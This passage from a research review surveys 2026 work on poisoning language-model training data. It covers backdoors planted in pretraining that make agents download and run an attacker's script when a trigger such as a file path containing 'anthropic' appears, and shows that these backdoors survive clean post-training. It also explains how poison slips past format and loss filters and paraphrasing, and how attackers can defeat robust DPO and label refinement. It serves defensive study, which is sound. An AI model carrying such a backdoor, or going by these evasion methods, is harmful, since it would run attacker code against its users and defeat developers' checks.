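The guarantee from voting covers a number of inserted documents rather than a fraction of the dataset, but voting needs too many models. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each, enough for a model of 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. According to the lethal dose conjecture, the best possible defence can withstand more poisons when the dataset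 is larger, but Souly and colleagues trained without such a defence.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, carried out a more dangerous attack, which succeeds if an agent issues a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. This later training used only clean data, in three stages: example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

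One trigger was a rare string of ten punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at the target company. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
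|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The rates look high because they allow 32 attempts. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. That is still dangerous for an agent that handles many requests. For the same model and trigger, clean training lowered the 92.7% only to 92.0% after the first stage and 91.3% after the second.

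The poisoned documents that worked best stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Imitation conversations in which an assistant issued the command reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief.

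Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

This study supports the concern about larger models but doesn't repeat the test of a constant number of poisoned documents, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text. It also shows that the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply generally. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the backdoor's success rate was 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500, which is still ten times 250.

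### How well filters find poisoned text

Attackers can get text into a training set in several ways. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can use public discussion interfaces to add text to other people's websites. The researchers also developed a way to estimate how much of that text remains after web pages are collected and filtered.

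In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of AI already use. One of these, Poison Fountain, gives web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code, but a standard code-filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of the tool's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline therefore removed 6.4% of the poisoned code and 5.0% of the ordinary code, which is barely better than discarding files at random.

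The filters mostly check format. One tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages, and adding a full stop to each paragraph of its output raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. A page from a tool of this kind had already entered FineWeb, the public training dataset that Hu and colleagues used. Language models were also not a reliable substitute for human reviewers. Six models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92. Zhang and colleagues traced the text into datasets but did not measure whether it changed a model's behaviour.

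Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested two filters on known backdoors in fine-tuning data for three tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the trigger was a different way of labelling the options. In the other two, it was the text's topic, for example when a tweet to be classified by sentiment was about AI. One filter flagged inputs with high perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. The other ranked examples by loss after two epochs of training on the poisoned data. They scored this ranking by the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

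| Task | Share poisoned | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Caught by perplexity, at most 5% false positives | Loss ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 5% | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Tweet sentiment | 10% | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Answering sensitive questions | 2% | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 0.000 |

Both filters did worse than chance because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Trimming would therefore mostly remove clean examples and raise the proportion of poisoned ones.

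A loss score of zero also means that removing the *lowest*-loss examples, as in Anti-Backdoor Learning, would have separated the poison almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues note that reversing the filter may help. But the gibberish documents would probably have high losses, so a defender again has to know the attack to choose whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples. None of these attacks tried to evade the filters. An attacker who expected the reversed filter could mix in poisoned examples that are harder to learn.

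Rewriting the data with another language model removes some triggers but leaves others. In Wu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing removed all the rare tokens and at least 99.2% of the invisible characters, but it kept the option labels every time and the AI topic at least 99.5% of the time. Backdoors using these last two triggers still succeeded more than 99% of the time after training on the rewritten data.

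Gradient-based filters would need a lot of computation at this scale. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one document's full gradient has 13 billion values, and Sever compares the gradients of all the documents. A defender could use only the last layer's gradients, as EPIC does, but would still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large training set. The experiments described earlier that applied spectral signatures to code included training sets with 1% poison, about 6,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

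Hu and colleagues argue that a filter must catch almost every poisoned document. In the gibberish attack, removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work. However, an attacker who expected this could publish 625 documents so that 250 survived. Even if the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to publish only 25,000. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter would also remove about 31,000 clean tokens for every poisoned token in the original attack.

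Developers can also test the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) tries candidate triggers and reports that this can recover single-token triggers. A candidate that produces the bad behaviour isn't always a planted trigger, since some phrases get around a model's safety training without any poisoning. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does, for example by requiring approval for risky commands. This doesn't depend on finding the poison or the trigger.

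### Wrong reference answers in reasoning training

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In a common method, GRPO, an attempt with reward $r$ gets the weight

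$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong reference answer misleads the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, the reference is 15, and the model answers 12 six times and 15 twice. Each wrong attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58, so training makes the mistake more likely. They call this active noise. If the reference were 9,000 and no attempt gave that answer, all the rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, which they call inactive noise.

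Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the model's most common answer to each problem in every epoch. After an initial phase, it replaces the reference with the current most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising over the epochs.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far.

The method relies on the model learning general skills from the correctly labelled problems and applying them to the others. In a run where half the reference answers were wrong, the model's most common answer was right for over 60% of problems before the replacements began and for over 80% afterwards.

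Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 maths problems. They created active noise by replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers during training. The table gives average scores in per cent on six maths benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before this training.

| Wrong references | Inactive noise, GRPO | Inactive noise, with refinement | Active noise, GRPO | Active noise, with refinement |
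|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement improved the score in every row. With 4,000 problems and 50% of the references wrong, it raised the score from 37.8 to 41.4 under active noise and from 40.5 to 46.1 under inactive noise. The size of the gain is uncertain, because under active noise the refined model did better with 50% wrong references than with 30%, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

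Trimming, which keeps only low-loss examples, also did badly here. With 50% active noise, it reduced the score from 35.5 to 18.1, below the untrained model, while selecting examples at random gave 34.8. Yang and colleagues explain that a low loss in this kind of training often means that the model's attempts at a problem were all right or all wrong. The model learns little from such problems, whether or not their reference answers are correct.

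Refinement could fail if an attacker chose problems on which the model usually makes the same mistake. If that wrong answer were already the model's most common one and became more common with training, both conditions would hold and the method would keep the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference.

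### Flipped comparisons in preference data

Developers also train models on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Let $m$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The loss is

$$\ell(m)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

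If someone recorded the comparison the wrong way round, DPO pushes the model towards the worse answer. Robust DPO, from 2024, corrects for this when each comparison is flipped at random with a known probability $\eta$ below one half:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m)-\eta\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\eta}$$

The second term subtracts the average effect of the flips. If $m$ is the shift towards the truly better answer, a correctly recorded comparison contributes $\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)$ and a flipped one $\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m)$. Their average is

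$$(1-\eta)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)+\eta\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m)=\ell(m)$$

which is the loss on clean data. With 10% random flips, ordinary DPO would learn to prefer an answer that is always better with only 90% confidence, and the correction removes this bias.

The calculation fails if an attacker chooses which comparisons to flip. Suppose 10% of comparisons are wrong by chance, but an attacker raises the share to 60% on one topic that makes up 1% of the data. The overall flip rate rises only to 10.5%, so the developer would still set $\eta$ to about 0.1. If a share $q$ of a topic's comparisons is flipped, with $q$ between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, the corrected loss is lowest when the model prefers the worse answer with probability

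$$\frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

For $q=0.6$ and $\eta=0.1$, this is 62.5%, compared with 60% under ordinary DPO, so the correction makes the model more confident in the attacker's preference. The correction helps when fewer than half of a topic's comparisons are flipped, but no $\eta$ below one half can restore the correct preference when more than half are.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO was harder to attack than training on example answers. Attack success was at most 30% with poisoned preference data, compared with at least 91.7% with poisoned example answers. The models learned the poisoned preferences, but the preferences carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.
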